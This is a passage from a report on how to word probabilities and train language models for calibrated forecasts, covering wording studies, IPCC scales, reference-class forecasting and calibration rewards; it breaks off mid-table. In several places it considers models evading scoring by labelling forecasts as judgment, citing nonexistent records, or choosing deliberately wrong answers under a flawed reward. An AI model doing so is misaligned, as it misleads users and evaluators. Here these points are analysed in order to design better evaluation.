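Confidence statements usually begin with "I am", and likelihood statements often begin with "there is". The psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen studied this difference in five experiments in 2016. Fox and Ülkümen (2017) summarize the results in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*. People took "I am 70% certain" as a personal view for which the speaker was accountable, and they took impersonal versions, such as "it is 70% certain", as more objective and more reliable. Participants also thought that a doctor could recommend a new treatment at a probability of about 60% if the phrasing was impersonal, but they wanted about 69% if it was personal.

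Løhre and Teigen suggested that the grammatical subject might matter more than the choice between "certain" and "probability". Fox and Ülkümen replied that the two choices convey different things. They varied each separately to show this, giving 192 people eight sentences about an 80% probability of rain, including "I am 80% certain", "It is 80% certain", "I think there is an 80% probability" and "There is an 80% probability". Impersonal phrasing made the statements seem 0.99 points more objective on a four-point scale. Likelihood words such as "probability" made the speaker seem to be thinking more about how often it rains after similar signs, but only by 0.13 points on another four-point scale.

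Løhre and Teigen objected that "I think there is an 80% probability" expresses uncertainty twice, so it isn't a clean counterpart to "I am 80% certain". Even so, the gap between 0.99 and 0.13 is a warning for developers. "There is a 5% chance of war" will sound like a finding even if a model guessed the number, and readers will learn very little from the word "chance" about whether anyone counted past wars.

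People also judge decision makers by how they word uncertainty. In Løhre and Teigen (2020), *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, people accepted uncertainty about a decision's outcome more readily from someone who said "It is uncertain" than from someone who said "I am uncertain". But they accepted "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone the decision and gather more information. A model that learns from users' approval might therefore learn to describe gaps in its knowledge as randomness in the world, although the two call for different actions and a user can try to fill the gaps.

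### What "a 30% chance of rain" refers to

Many people misread even rain forecasts, whose probabilities are backed by a long record. A 30% chance of rain means roughly that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with that forecast. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) asked 750 people in five cities what it meant. The options were that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time tomorrow, or in 30% of the region.

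About two-thirds of the respondents in New York chose the correct answer, that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time. Others gave different answers, such as that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. Respondents in Amsterdam did poorly even though Dutch forecasters had been publishing rain probabilities since 1975. The Dutch meteorological institute's website explained these probabilities partly by how many regions would get wet.

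People who choose the time or region answer think that rain is certain and only its extent is in doubt. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the format, because a single-event probability does not name its reference class. They give the example of a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of sexual problems on the antidepressant Prozac. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed less anxious once he said so.

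Later surveys confirm that many people misunderstand the forecast, but also show that results depend on how researchers word the answers. In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig put the question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23% chose the correct answer, about days, and 47% thought the figure referred to a share of the area. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% chose the correct answer and 21% chose the one about area.

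*Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) argues that people reject the wording "30% of the days like tomorrow" because it is hard to picture. The study instead said that rain would fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", where the ensemble is the set of computer simulations behind the probability. Among people who chose one of the listed answers, 67% were correct, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the wording about days. Part of this improvement may be spurious, because 29% of participants in a pilot thought the new wording referred to a number of forecasters, and the main survey did not offer that mistake as a separate answer.

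When a model outputs "there is a 30% chance", users may not know what the 30% is a share of, even if the estimate is based on an excellent record of past cases. Naming the class of cases being counted, as in "it rains on about 3 in 10 days with this forecast", could prevent most of these misreadings.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its authors describe uncertainty on two scales. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on this practice, calls the resulting language highly specialised. The confidence scale is qualitative. Authors judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement about it is low, medium or high. They then combine the two judgments into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. The likelihood scale assigns fixed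 probabilities to words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC uses "confidence" differently from the psychologists. Someone who is "90% sure" of a fact is giving the probability that it is true, which is first-order uncertainty. When an IPCC author has "high confidence" in a finding, the term describes how much to trust the finding, which is closer to second-order uncertainty.

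The panel's 2021 report used both scales for climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% that the true value lies in that range. The confidence scale describes how well the evidence supports each limit, and the panel had high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. The evidence came from the physics of clouds and other processes, temperature records since the nineteenth century and ancient climates. It rules out values below 2°C more firmly than values above 5°C, so the upper limit, which matters to planners worried about extreme warming, is more likely to be revised.

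Under the same method, a fair coin would get a 50% probability of heads with very high confidence. A forecast of war between two states that have never fought would get low confidence, because evidence is limited and agreement is low. The IPCC generally attaches likelihoods only to findings in which it has high confidence, so it would probably give no number for the war. That policy suits a body that summarizes published science better than it would suit a chatbot, because a user who has to decide whether to open an office in one of the two countries still needs an estimate.

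Readers often misjudge the likelihood terms. In a national survey that David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell published in 2012, Americans read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and they did better when the text gave numbers beside the words. Readers also confuse the likelihood scale with the confidence scale, which includes agreement among experts. The IPCC recommends "unlikely" over positive phrases such as "a small probability" for low-probability outcomes. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that people perceived less scientific consensus behind outcomes described with negative terms such as "unlikely".

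IPCC authors have also had trouble with the framework. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes criticism that they applied it inconsistently in the fifth assessment report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. When Janzwood wrote, the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, and the sixth assessment used the same terms. If trained scientists with written guidance struggle to distinguish the scales, a model is unlikely to do it well just because a prompt asks it to use both.

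### What models' words reflect

Research on language models has mostly measured how much uncertainty their wording expresses, rather than whether their choice between "sure" and "chance" depends on the kind of event. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva (2024) asked models, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini, each factual question many times and treated conflicting answers as a sign of uncertainty. The models usually answered without hedging even when their answers conflicted. They hedged more when prompts encouraged it, but the hedges corresponded poorly to the conflicts between answers.

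In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ziwei Ji and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in models' internal activations that governs how uncertain the wording sounds. Its strength correlated only moderately with how much the meaning of a model's answers varied when it answered the same question repeatedly. The wording therefore tracks an internal state, but that state seems to be partly a general tendency to hedge.

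Neither study separates uncertainty based on counts from uncertainty based on judgment, and both used models that are now old. A developer could test whether a model makes this distinction by asking it questions to which it assigns the same probability for different reasons. Questions at 50% could include the next toss of a fair coin, a fair coin already tossed but hidden under someone's hand, the first toss of a bent coin, and a political event without close precedents. If the model's wording depended on whether the outcome could already be known, it would describe the hidden coin differently from the next toss, whereas if it depended on the evidence, it would describe those two alike and the bent coin differently.

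Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and answered more questions correctly themselves. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This fits the experiments in which people treated "I am" as a statement about the speaker's own reliability.

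Developers' published rules call for honesty about uncertainty in general. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganized in October 2026, told models to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. They recommended everyday language, with percentages only on request. None of these texts tells a model to distinguish probabilities based on frequencies from those based on judgment.

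### Whether equal probabilities should get different wording

The main reason to word frequency-based and singular-event uncertainty differently is to tell listeners what a probability is based on, and so how easily new evidence might change it. This can help a user decide whether to wait, buy insurance or ask a second expert.

The main objection to varying the wording is that equal probabilities justify the same choice in a single decision, so wording that changes the choice does harm. In the treatment experiment, people demanded a probability nine percentage points higher when the statement was personal than when it was impersonal. Personal wording can also make an option more attractive. In unpublished work that Ülkümen and colleagues describe, most people would rather send an essay to a journal whose editor was "80% sure" of publishing it than to one whose editor saw "an 80% chance".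 The preference was much weaker when mail clerks made the same statements. A model that varied its phrasing would push users towards or away from an option in ways that its developer could not easily predict.

Softer wording can also protect forecasters from blame. Ülkümen and colleagues report that people would be more inclined to promote an executive who said "I am 70% sure that sales will increase" than one who gave "a 70% chance" if the forecast was right, and more inclined to fire the first if it was wrong. Companies may already take advantage of this. In a study of earnings calls from more than 1,000 American companies, words such as "chance" and "probability" were more frequent when profits fell short of analysts' forecasts. If a model could label its difficult forecasts as judgment and leave out the number, nobody could score them.

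English usage creates another problem for a rule based on "sure" and "chance", because speakers choose between these words by whether an event is knowable or random. Most people would probably use "chance" for both the next coin flip and the war, since both lie in the future and outside the speaker's control. The listener then couldn't tell which probability is based on frequencies and which is a judgement about a singular event. For a coin that has already landed under someone's hand, the convention favours "sure", although the evidence for the 50% has not changed.

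A better rule is to give every probability in the same form and add a clause about its basis. A model could say "50%, from a long record of coin tosses" and "5%, my judgment from a few loosely similar conflicts", perhaps adding a range to the estimate for war. Listeners would not have to guess the evidence from the model's choice of noun. Evaluators could score both numbers in the same way, so a model could not use the clause to excuse a bad forecast. The model might still cite a record that does not exist or does not fit the case, but a user or an evaluator can look up a named record.

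## Reference-class forecasting: treating a one-off event as one of many

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he asked the members to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

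One member, Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development, had given an estimate in that range. Kahneman then asked him how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten more years. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the textbook was never used.

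Writing this textbook was a singular event, but Fox's answers placed it in a class of similar projects with known outcomes. A language model can try to do the same for a war, an election or a construction project. If the class is good, part of the forecast is then based on frequencies, like the 50% for a coin flip.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's first approach the inside view. A forecaster who takes it looks at the details of the case, such as the plan, the progress so far and the obstacles that come to mind. Kahneman's team knew how many chapters it had planned and how long the first two had taken, and it extrapolated from those. Nobody allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that later slowed the work. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but something of the kind usually happens in a long project.

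A forecaster who takes the outside view starts with a baseline prediction drawn from the outcomes of similar cases. This baseline is the best forecast for someone who knows only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts it for what is special about the case. For example, the baseline for the height of an unknown woman in New York City is the average height of women there. The estimate should rise if her son is the starting center of his high school's basketball team.

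Fox already knew how the other teams had fared when he wrote down his optimistic estimate, but he did not connect the two until Kahneman asked. Similarly, a language model may have learned a base rate from its training data and still not use it.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a paper from 1979, Kahneman and Tversky set out a procedure for correcting such estimates:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find out how outcomes in the class are distributed, including the average.
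3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such intuitive estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation r between 0 and 1.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average).

For the textbook, the intuitive estimate was two years, and the middle of Fox's range was 8.5. If the correlation between such estimates and actual times had been only 0.2, the corrected estimate would be 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years. The corrected estimate would be 8.5 years if the correlation were 0 and would stay at two years if it were 1. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, notes that the procedure also widens the forecaster's range towards the range of the class. The calculation covers only teams that finished, so a full forecast would also include the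 40% chance of never finishing.

### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a method for public works, called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a class of completed projects that is large enough for statistics but still comparable with the new one. Next comes the distribution of their cost overruns, measured after inflation from the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution and reads off an uplift, the percentage to add to its estimate. The uplift depends on how much risk of exceeding the budget the funder will accept:

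| Accepted risk of exceeding the budget | Uplift for roads (172 past projects) | Uplift for rail (46 past projects) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

A government that funds many projects can use the first row, because savings on some will offset overruns on others. For a single project with no spare money, Flyvbjerg recommends the lower rows.

The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a new tram system in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the budget should have been £357 million (£255 million × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million (£255 million × 1.57) for an 80% chance. According to *Delusion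 and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the proposal.

Nobody can score that forecast, because Edinburgh eventually built a line to a different plan. By December 2007 the estimate for this line, from the airport to Newhaven, was £498 million. The planners had included a risk allowance of 15% of construction costs, which they thought was 90% likely to be enough. The tram opened in 2014, three years late and on a shortened route, at a cost of £776 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52% after adjusting for inflation.

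That is a fairly ordinary result for a rail project, since half of the reference class overran by about 40% or more and a fifth by more than 57%. The true overrun was probably larger, because the city got a shorter line than it had budgeted for and the council had charged some of the costs to other budgets. The Herald reported that the public inquiry's best estimate of the cost was £835.7 million.

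### Two classes for one tram

Suppose someone had asked in 2007 whether the Edinburgh tram would cost at least 40% more than its approved estimate, after adjusting for inflation. The base rate from the 46 rail projects is about 50%. But the planners could also compare the tram with seven light-rail schemes in Dublin, Nottingham, Manchester, Sheffield, the West Midlands, London's Docklands and Croydon. None of those had overrun by more than 25%, so the base rate from them is 0%.

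Both classes are defensible. The seven schemes used the same kind of technology in British and Irish cities, while the rail class included metros and high-speed lines. But the larger rail class gives a much more stable rate, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using at least 20 to 30 projects.

Seven cases are too few to justify 0%. The formula used earlier for a coin of unknown bias, (h + 1)/(n + 2), gives 1/9, or 11%, for an event that has not happened in seven trials. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the classes. If the true rate were 50%, seven schemes in a row would avoid a large overrun less than 1% of the time.

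Part of the gap may come from what each class counts. The planners measured the seven overruns from the construction price at contract award, which usually follows the decision to build, so their figures would miss any increase between the two. Höltgen observes that forecasters also choose how to define the event, such as how much rain counts as rain. A base rate from very similar projects can therefore measure a different event from the one being forecast.

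Flyvbjerg and Budzier favour the broader class. They found that light-rail projects were statistically similar to other rail projects, so restricting the class to light rail would discard useful information. They recommend using statistical tests to decide which project types belong together. Even then, the rates can change as data accumulate. A newer, larger set of rail projects had a lower overrun at the 40th percentile than the 2004 data and a higher one at the 80th.

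The tram's overrun of more than 40% counts against the 0%, but one outcome cannot show that 50% was right.

### Whether the outside view improves accuracy

The story of Kahneman's textbook project is weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke", and Fox relied on memory rather than records. Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and may reveal that an inside-view estimate is far off.

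Flyvbjerg's evidence covers many more cases. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 20.4% for roads, and cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years of data. Random errors would roughly cancel out, but these were mostly underestimates, so adding the typical past overrun should bring new estimates closer to actual costs if new projects resemble old ones. This argument is not a test of how well the corrected forecasts perform. Such a test would also be hard to interpret, since contractors may spend a larger reserve simply because it is there.

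Experiments suggest that even a brief reminder of the outside view reduces overconfidence. Flyvbjerg describes one in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. They rated their expected performance 20% lower than the first group did, though they were still overconfident.

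Forecasting tournaments provide evidence on political events, which are closer to what users ask language models about. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock reported on four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some forecasters received less than an hour of training in skills that included looking for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The training also covered updating forecasts and learning from past mistakes, among other skills, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reference classes.

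### Telling a model to start from a base rate

Tetlock and Mellers later helped test whether similar advice works on language models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 100 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions covered politics, conflict, economics, weather and other subjects, and their answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers used a control prompt containing only a request for a probability, and 37 others that added or changed an instruction.

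The table shows how some of these instructions changed the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement. The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, while the simpler one did not. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
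| Say how many of 100 similar cases would have this outcome | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Estimate rates for several reference classes and weight them | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Consider how one similar past event unfolded | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Start from a prior and update it for each piece of information | +0.030* | +0.025* |
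| Write five candidate answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033* | +0.028* |

The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The two best instructions improved the score by roughly 5% to 7%, but the main analysis could not distinguish this from chance. Some of the gain may not have come from finding good base rates. Both instructions lowered the average forecast from about 45% to 43%, which would help on any set of questions where most of the events did not happen.

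The tram example seems to call for weighing several reference classes, yet instructing models to do so made almost no difference. Instructing them to reason in Bayesian terms made forecasts worse, even though that prompt also told them to begin with historical data or general knowledge. It differed in requiring a new probability after each piece of information. Forecasts under this prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 under the control prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning, which would mean that the adjustments, rather than the starting point, made the forecasts worse.

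A second experiment tested 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts reliably improved accuracy. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning changed the score by 0.000 in the main analysis. A prompt written by superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, worsened the score by 0.023.

These 2024 models could not search for information, so they had to recall or guess a base rate, whereas Flyvbjerg's method requires data on actual projects. Schoenegger and colleagues also scored only the final forecasts, so their results do not show whether a model started from a wrong base rate or adjusted a good one badly.

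### Forecasting agents that can look things up

More recent systems can search for evidence and do calculations. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The outcomes were already known, but the models could read only news published up to each forecast date. The models' instructions included "Set the outside view first", followed by advice to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justified.

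The prompt also gave a formula for turning past counts into a probability. If an event happened k times in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next t years is

1 − exp(−kt/n).

If a country has had two coups in 40 years, the estimated probability of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − exp(−2 × 10/40), or about 39%. This formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that one coup does not make another more likely, so the estimate still needs adjustment.

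Research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models. Ye and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2 and covers questions with several possible answers, so their scores cannot be compared with those in the table above. The best model scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market's prices.

The models received the base-rate instruction both with and without tools, so this success is not evidence that the instruction helped. Without tools, four of the 12 models scored worse than a forecaster who gave every option the same probability. The instruction was clearly not enough by itself, but how much it contributed is unknown because no version of the prompt omitted it. The news archive began only in March 2025, so an agent could not use it to count decades of coups directly. The agent had to find an article that gave the total or rely on what the model had learned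 in training.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air in the same environment, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The model could run code to estimate base rates, but its reward depended only on the accuracy of its probabilities and correct formatting. This kind of training can teach a model to use reference classes if they help, but it does not directly reward the model for reporting them honestly.

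### What a model should disclose

When a forecast combines past cases with judgment, the model has to explain both. For the tram, it could have answered: "I estimate a 45% chance of an overrun of at least 40%. About half of 46 completed rail projects overran by that much. None of seven British and Irish light-rail schemes did, but that group is small and its overruns were measured from a later stage. I lowered the rail figure by five points because of those seven schemes."

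This answer includes the reference class and its size, the main rival class, and the adjustment. The 50% is a frequency, and the five-point reduction is a judgment about one tram. Including the rival class shows how much the answer depends on the choice of reference class, which a large sample alone would not reveal.

The adjustment to the base rate deserves as much attention as the choice of reference class. In a draft business case from 2005, Edinburgh's planners reduced their allowance for optimism from 44% to 24%. They cited their progress in managing 237 identified risks, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that only construction could show whether that management worked. Under Flyvbjerg's rule, planners may use a lower allowance only with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the projects in the class. A model could follow a similar rule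 by stating which fact about the case justifies each departure from the base rate.

Recording both numbers would also let evaluators calculate one Brier score for the base rates and another for the final forecasts, using a large set of questions whose outcomes are known. If the base rates scored better, the model's adjustments would be making its forecasts less accurate, as they may have done under the Bayesian prompt.

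### Judgment in the choice of class

A sceptic can reply that reference-class forecasting only moves the judgment to an earlier step. Someone has to decide that a tram belongs with 46 rail projects rather than seven light-rail schemes, and counting past cases can't settle that choice. The choice can also be self-serving. Edinburgh's planners at one point classified the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category whose data came from only three road projects. A language model could likewise settle on a probability first and then find a class to support it, so its answer would look more objective than a guess but have no better basis.

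Choosing a reference class still takes judgment, as the sceptic says, but stating the class lets critics examine that choice. They can ask why a tram project should be compared with a bypass, look for missing projects or check how the overruns were measured. Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined the planners' documents in this way, though Flyvbjerg was not neutral because he had helped to compile the rival rail data. If the planners had published only a total, critics could not have seen that it was based on road projects.

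Such criticism sometimes comes beforehand. Arup warned in 2004 that the allowances for optimism were probably too low, and the government agency Transport Scotland later called a 12% risk allowance optimistic. The project went ahead with a similar allowance. The critics got their evidence from disclosed information, but no one was required to act on it.

Evaluators can test whether a model uses the reference class it names by giving it the same question with data from a different class and seeing whether the forecast changes. If the overrun rate in the model's chosen class falls from 50% to 10%, with no other change in the evidence, and the model still answers 45%, it probably isn't basing its forecast on that class. The test requires at least one usable class, which some unprecedented events do not have.

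## Rewarding models for calibrated answers and forecasts

Telling a language model to start from a base rate has improved its forecasts only slightly. Developers can also train the model to state better probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward that includes a proper scoring rule should teach the model to state probabilities that match how often it is right. This has worked fairly well, but it doesn't reward the model for telling users what a probability is based on.

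### Confidence in the model's own answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to follow each answer to a maths question with a statement such as "90% confidence". As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, they set each target to the model's accuracy on a group of similar questions. If GPT-3 got 70% of a group right, the target for questions of that kind was 70%. The targets were therefore base rates, and the reference class was the model's own answers, much like Knight's class of one person's earlier judgments. GPT-3 stayed moderately calibrated when the questions changed.

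In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The models did this well, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of questions.

Lin and colleagues found evidence that GPT-3 was responding to uncertainty about its own answers rather than copying human examples. Without training like theirs, a model's stated confidence may reflect its uncertainty less well. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research suggesting that models' confidence scores mimic the language of their training text, and cites work that found the scores too high.

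### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so the model learns to guess with confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) as a remedy. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

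reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Overstating its confidence therefore lowers the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.27.

The point for correctness removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. If the reward consisted only of the penalty, a model could avoid any loss by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, while a calibrated answer with 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Under RLCR, the wrong answer still earns 0, but the calibrated one earns 0.36 on average. A calibrated answer with probability p of being right earns an average of p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to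 be correct.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule that lacks this property. It penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and this penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared penalty, the honest 60% answer would receive an average reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the deliberately wrong answer would receive.

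Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They measured calibration error, where lower is better, by grouping the answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

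| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other test sets | Calibration error on six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, RLCR cut calibration error on maths tests from 0.26 to 0.10. Changing the reward helped much more than changing the prompt. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

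An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the RLCR model answered the same question several times, it sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

### The chance of being right and the chance of an event

Damani and colleagues note that their formulation does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. On a factual question, the model's confidence reflects only gaps in its knowledge or reasoning.

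For a question about the future, a model's confidence in its answer can also be the probability of an event. If a user asks who the next prime minister will be and the model names a candidate with 40% confidence, 40% is both the chance that the answer is right and the chance that the candidate takes office. For yes-or-no questions, the model's confidence and the probability of the event can differ. If a model answers "no" with 80% confidence when asked whether a merger will go through, the implied probability of the merger is 20%, and an evaluator who recorded it as 80% would reverse the forecast.

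The two quantities are completely distinct when the answer is itself a probability. A model might answer 50% both for a fair coin landing heads and for a merger going through, but have much more second-order uncertainty about the merger. RLCR could score the model's confidence in the coin answer because the correct probability is known. There is no reference probability for the merger, so the developer can only compare the 50% with the outcome.

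### Training on resolved questions

Training on outcomes requires many resolved questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made theirs from news articles. Their dataset, OpenForesight, began with 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including CNN and the Irish Times. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions per article, each with a short answer taken from the text. The same method produced a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, with the answer Yulia Svyrydenko.

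A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best one from each article and rewrote any that gave away the answer. Chandak and colleagues also dropped questions with numerical answers and those resolved before 2024. This left 52,183 of the 744,963 draft questions. The rewriting was needed because over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting.

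On these harder questions, the model trained with the RLCR reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. This happened because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of 0.05² = 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues therefore gave another full point for a correct answer, which raises the average for the same guess to 0.0525. With this reward, which they call "accuracy plus Brier", the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The model still does best by stating its confidence honestly, because the extra point does not depend on the stated confidence.

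The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, learned from these questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, and its calibration also improved on tests of factual knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) point out that nobody had tested whether the model's skill carries over to expert tournaments or to bets with real money.

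The news extracts in each prompt also limited what the model could learn. When Ye and colleagues applied the same method to the larger GLM-4.5-Air and let it search for its own evidence, its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, on a scale from 0 to 2. The trained model used its research tools about 8 times per forecast, down from 12 before training. Its score on another benchmark, FutureX, improved from 0.612 to 0.583.

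Developers can avoid leaked answers altogether by training models on events that have not happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast events due to resolve the next day, then calculated the rewards once the outcomes were known. Three open models improved over successive rounds of this training. However, daily updates favour questions with quick answers, and many of the singular events people ask about take years to resolve.

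### Learning to search, and a distortion in the reward

AlphaBet, a training method from October 2026, lowered GLM-4.5-Air's score on Forecast-Dojo to 0.626 and its score on FutureX from 0.612 to 0.528. Ye and colleagues had GLM-4.5-Air research and forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the outcome. When they used one date per event, the Forecast-Dojo score fell only to 0.668.

They also measured how much of the gain came from better research and how much from better use of evidence. The untrained model scored 0.016 better with articles that the trained model had found than with its own. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities better.

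A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still learn the wrong probabilities if the training procedure rescales the rewards. In a common procedure called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a true probability of 25%, and the model forecasts 20% in one attempt and 30% in another. Both forecasts are equally far from the true probability, so training should favour neither.

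| Outcome | Chance | Penalty for 20% | Penalty for 30% | Advantage of the better forecast | Advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
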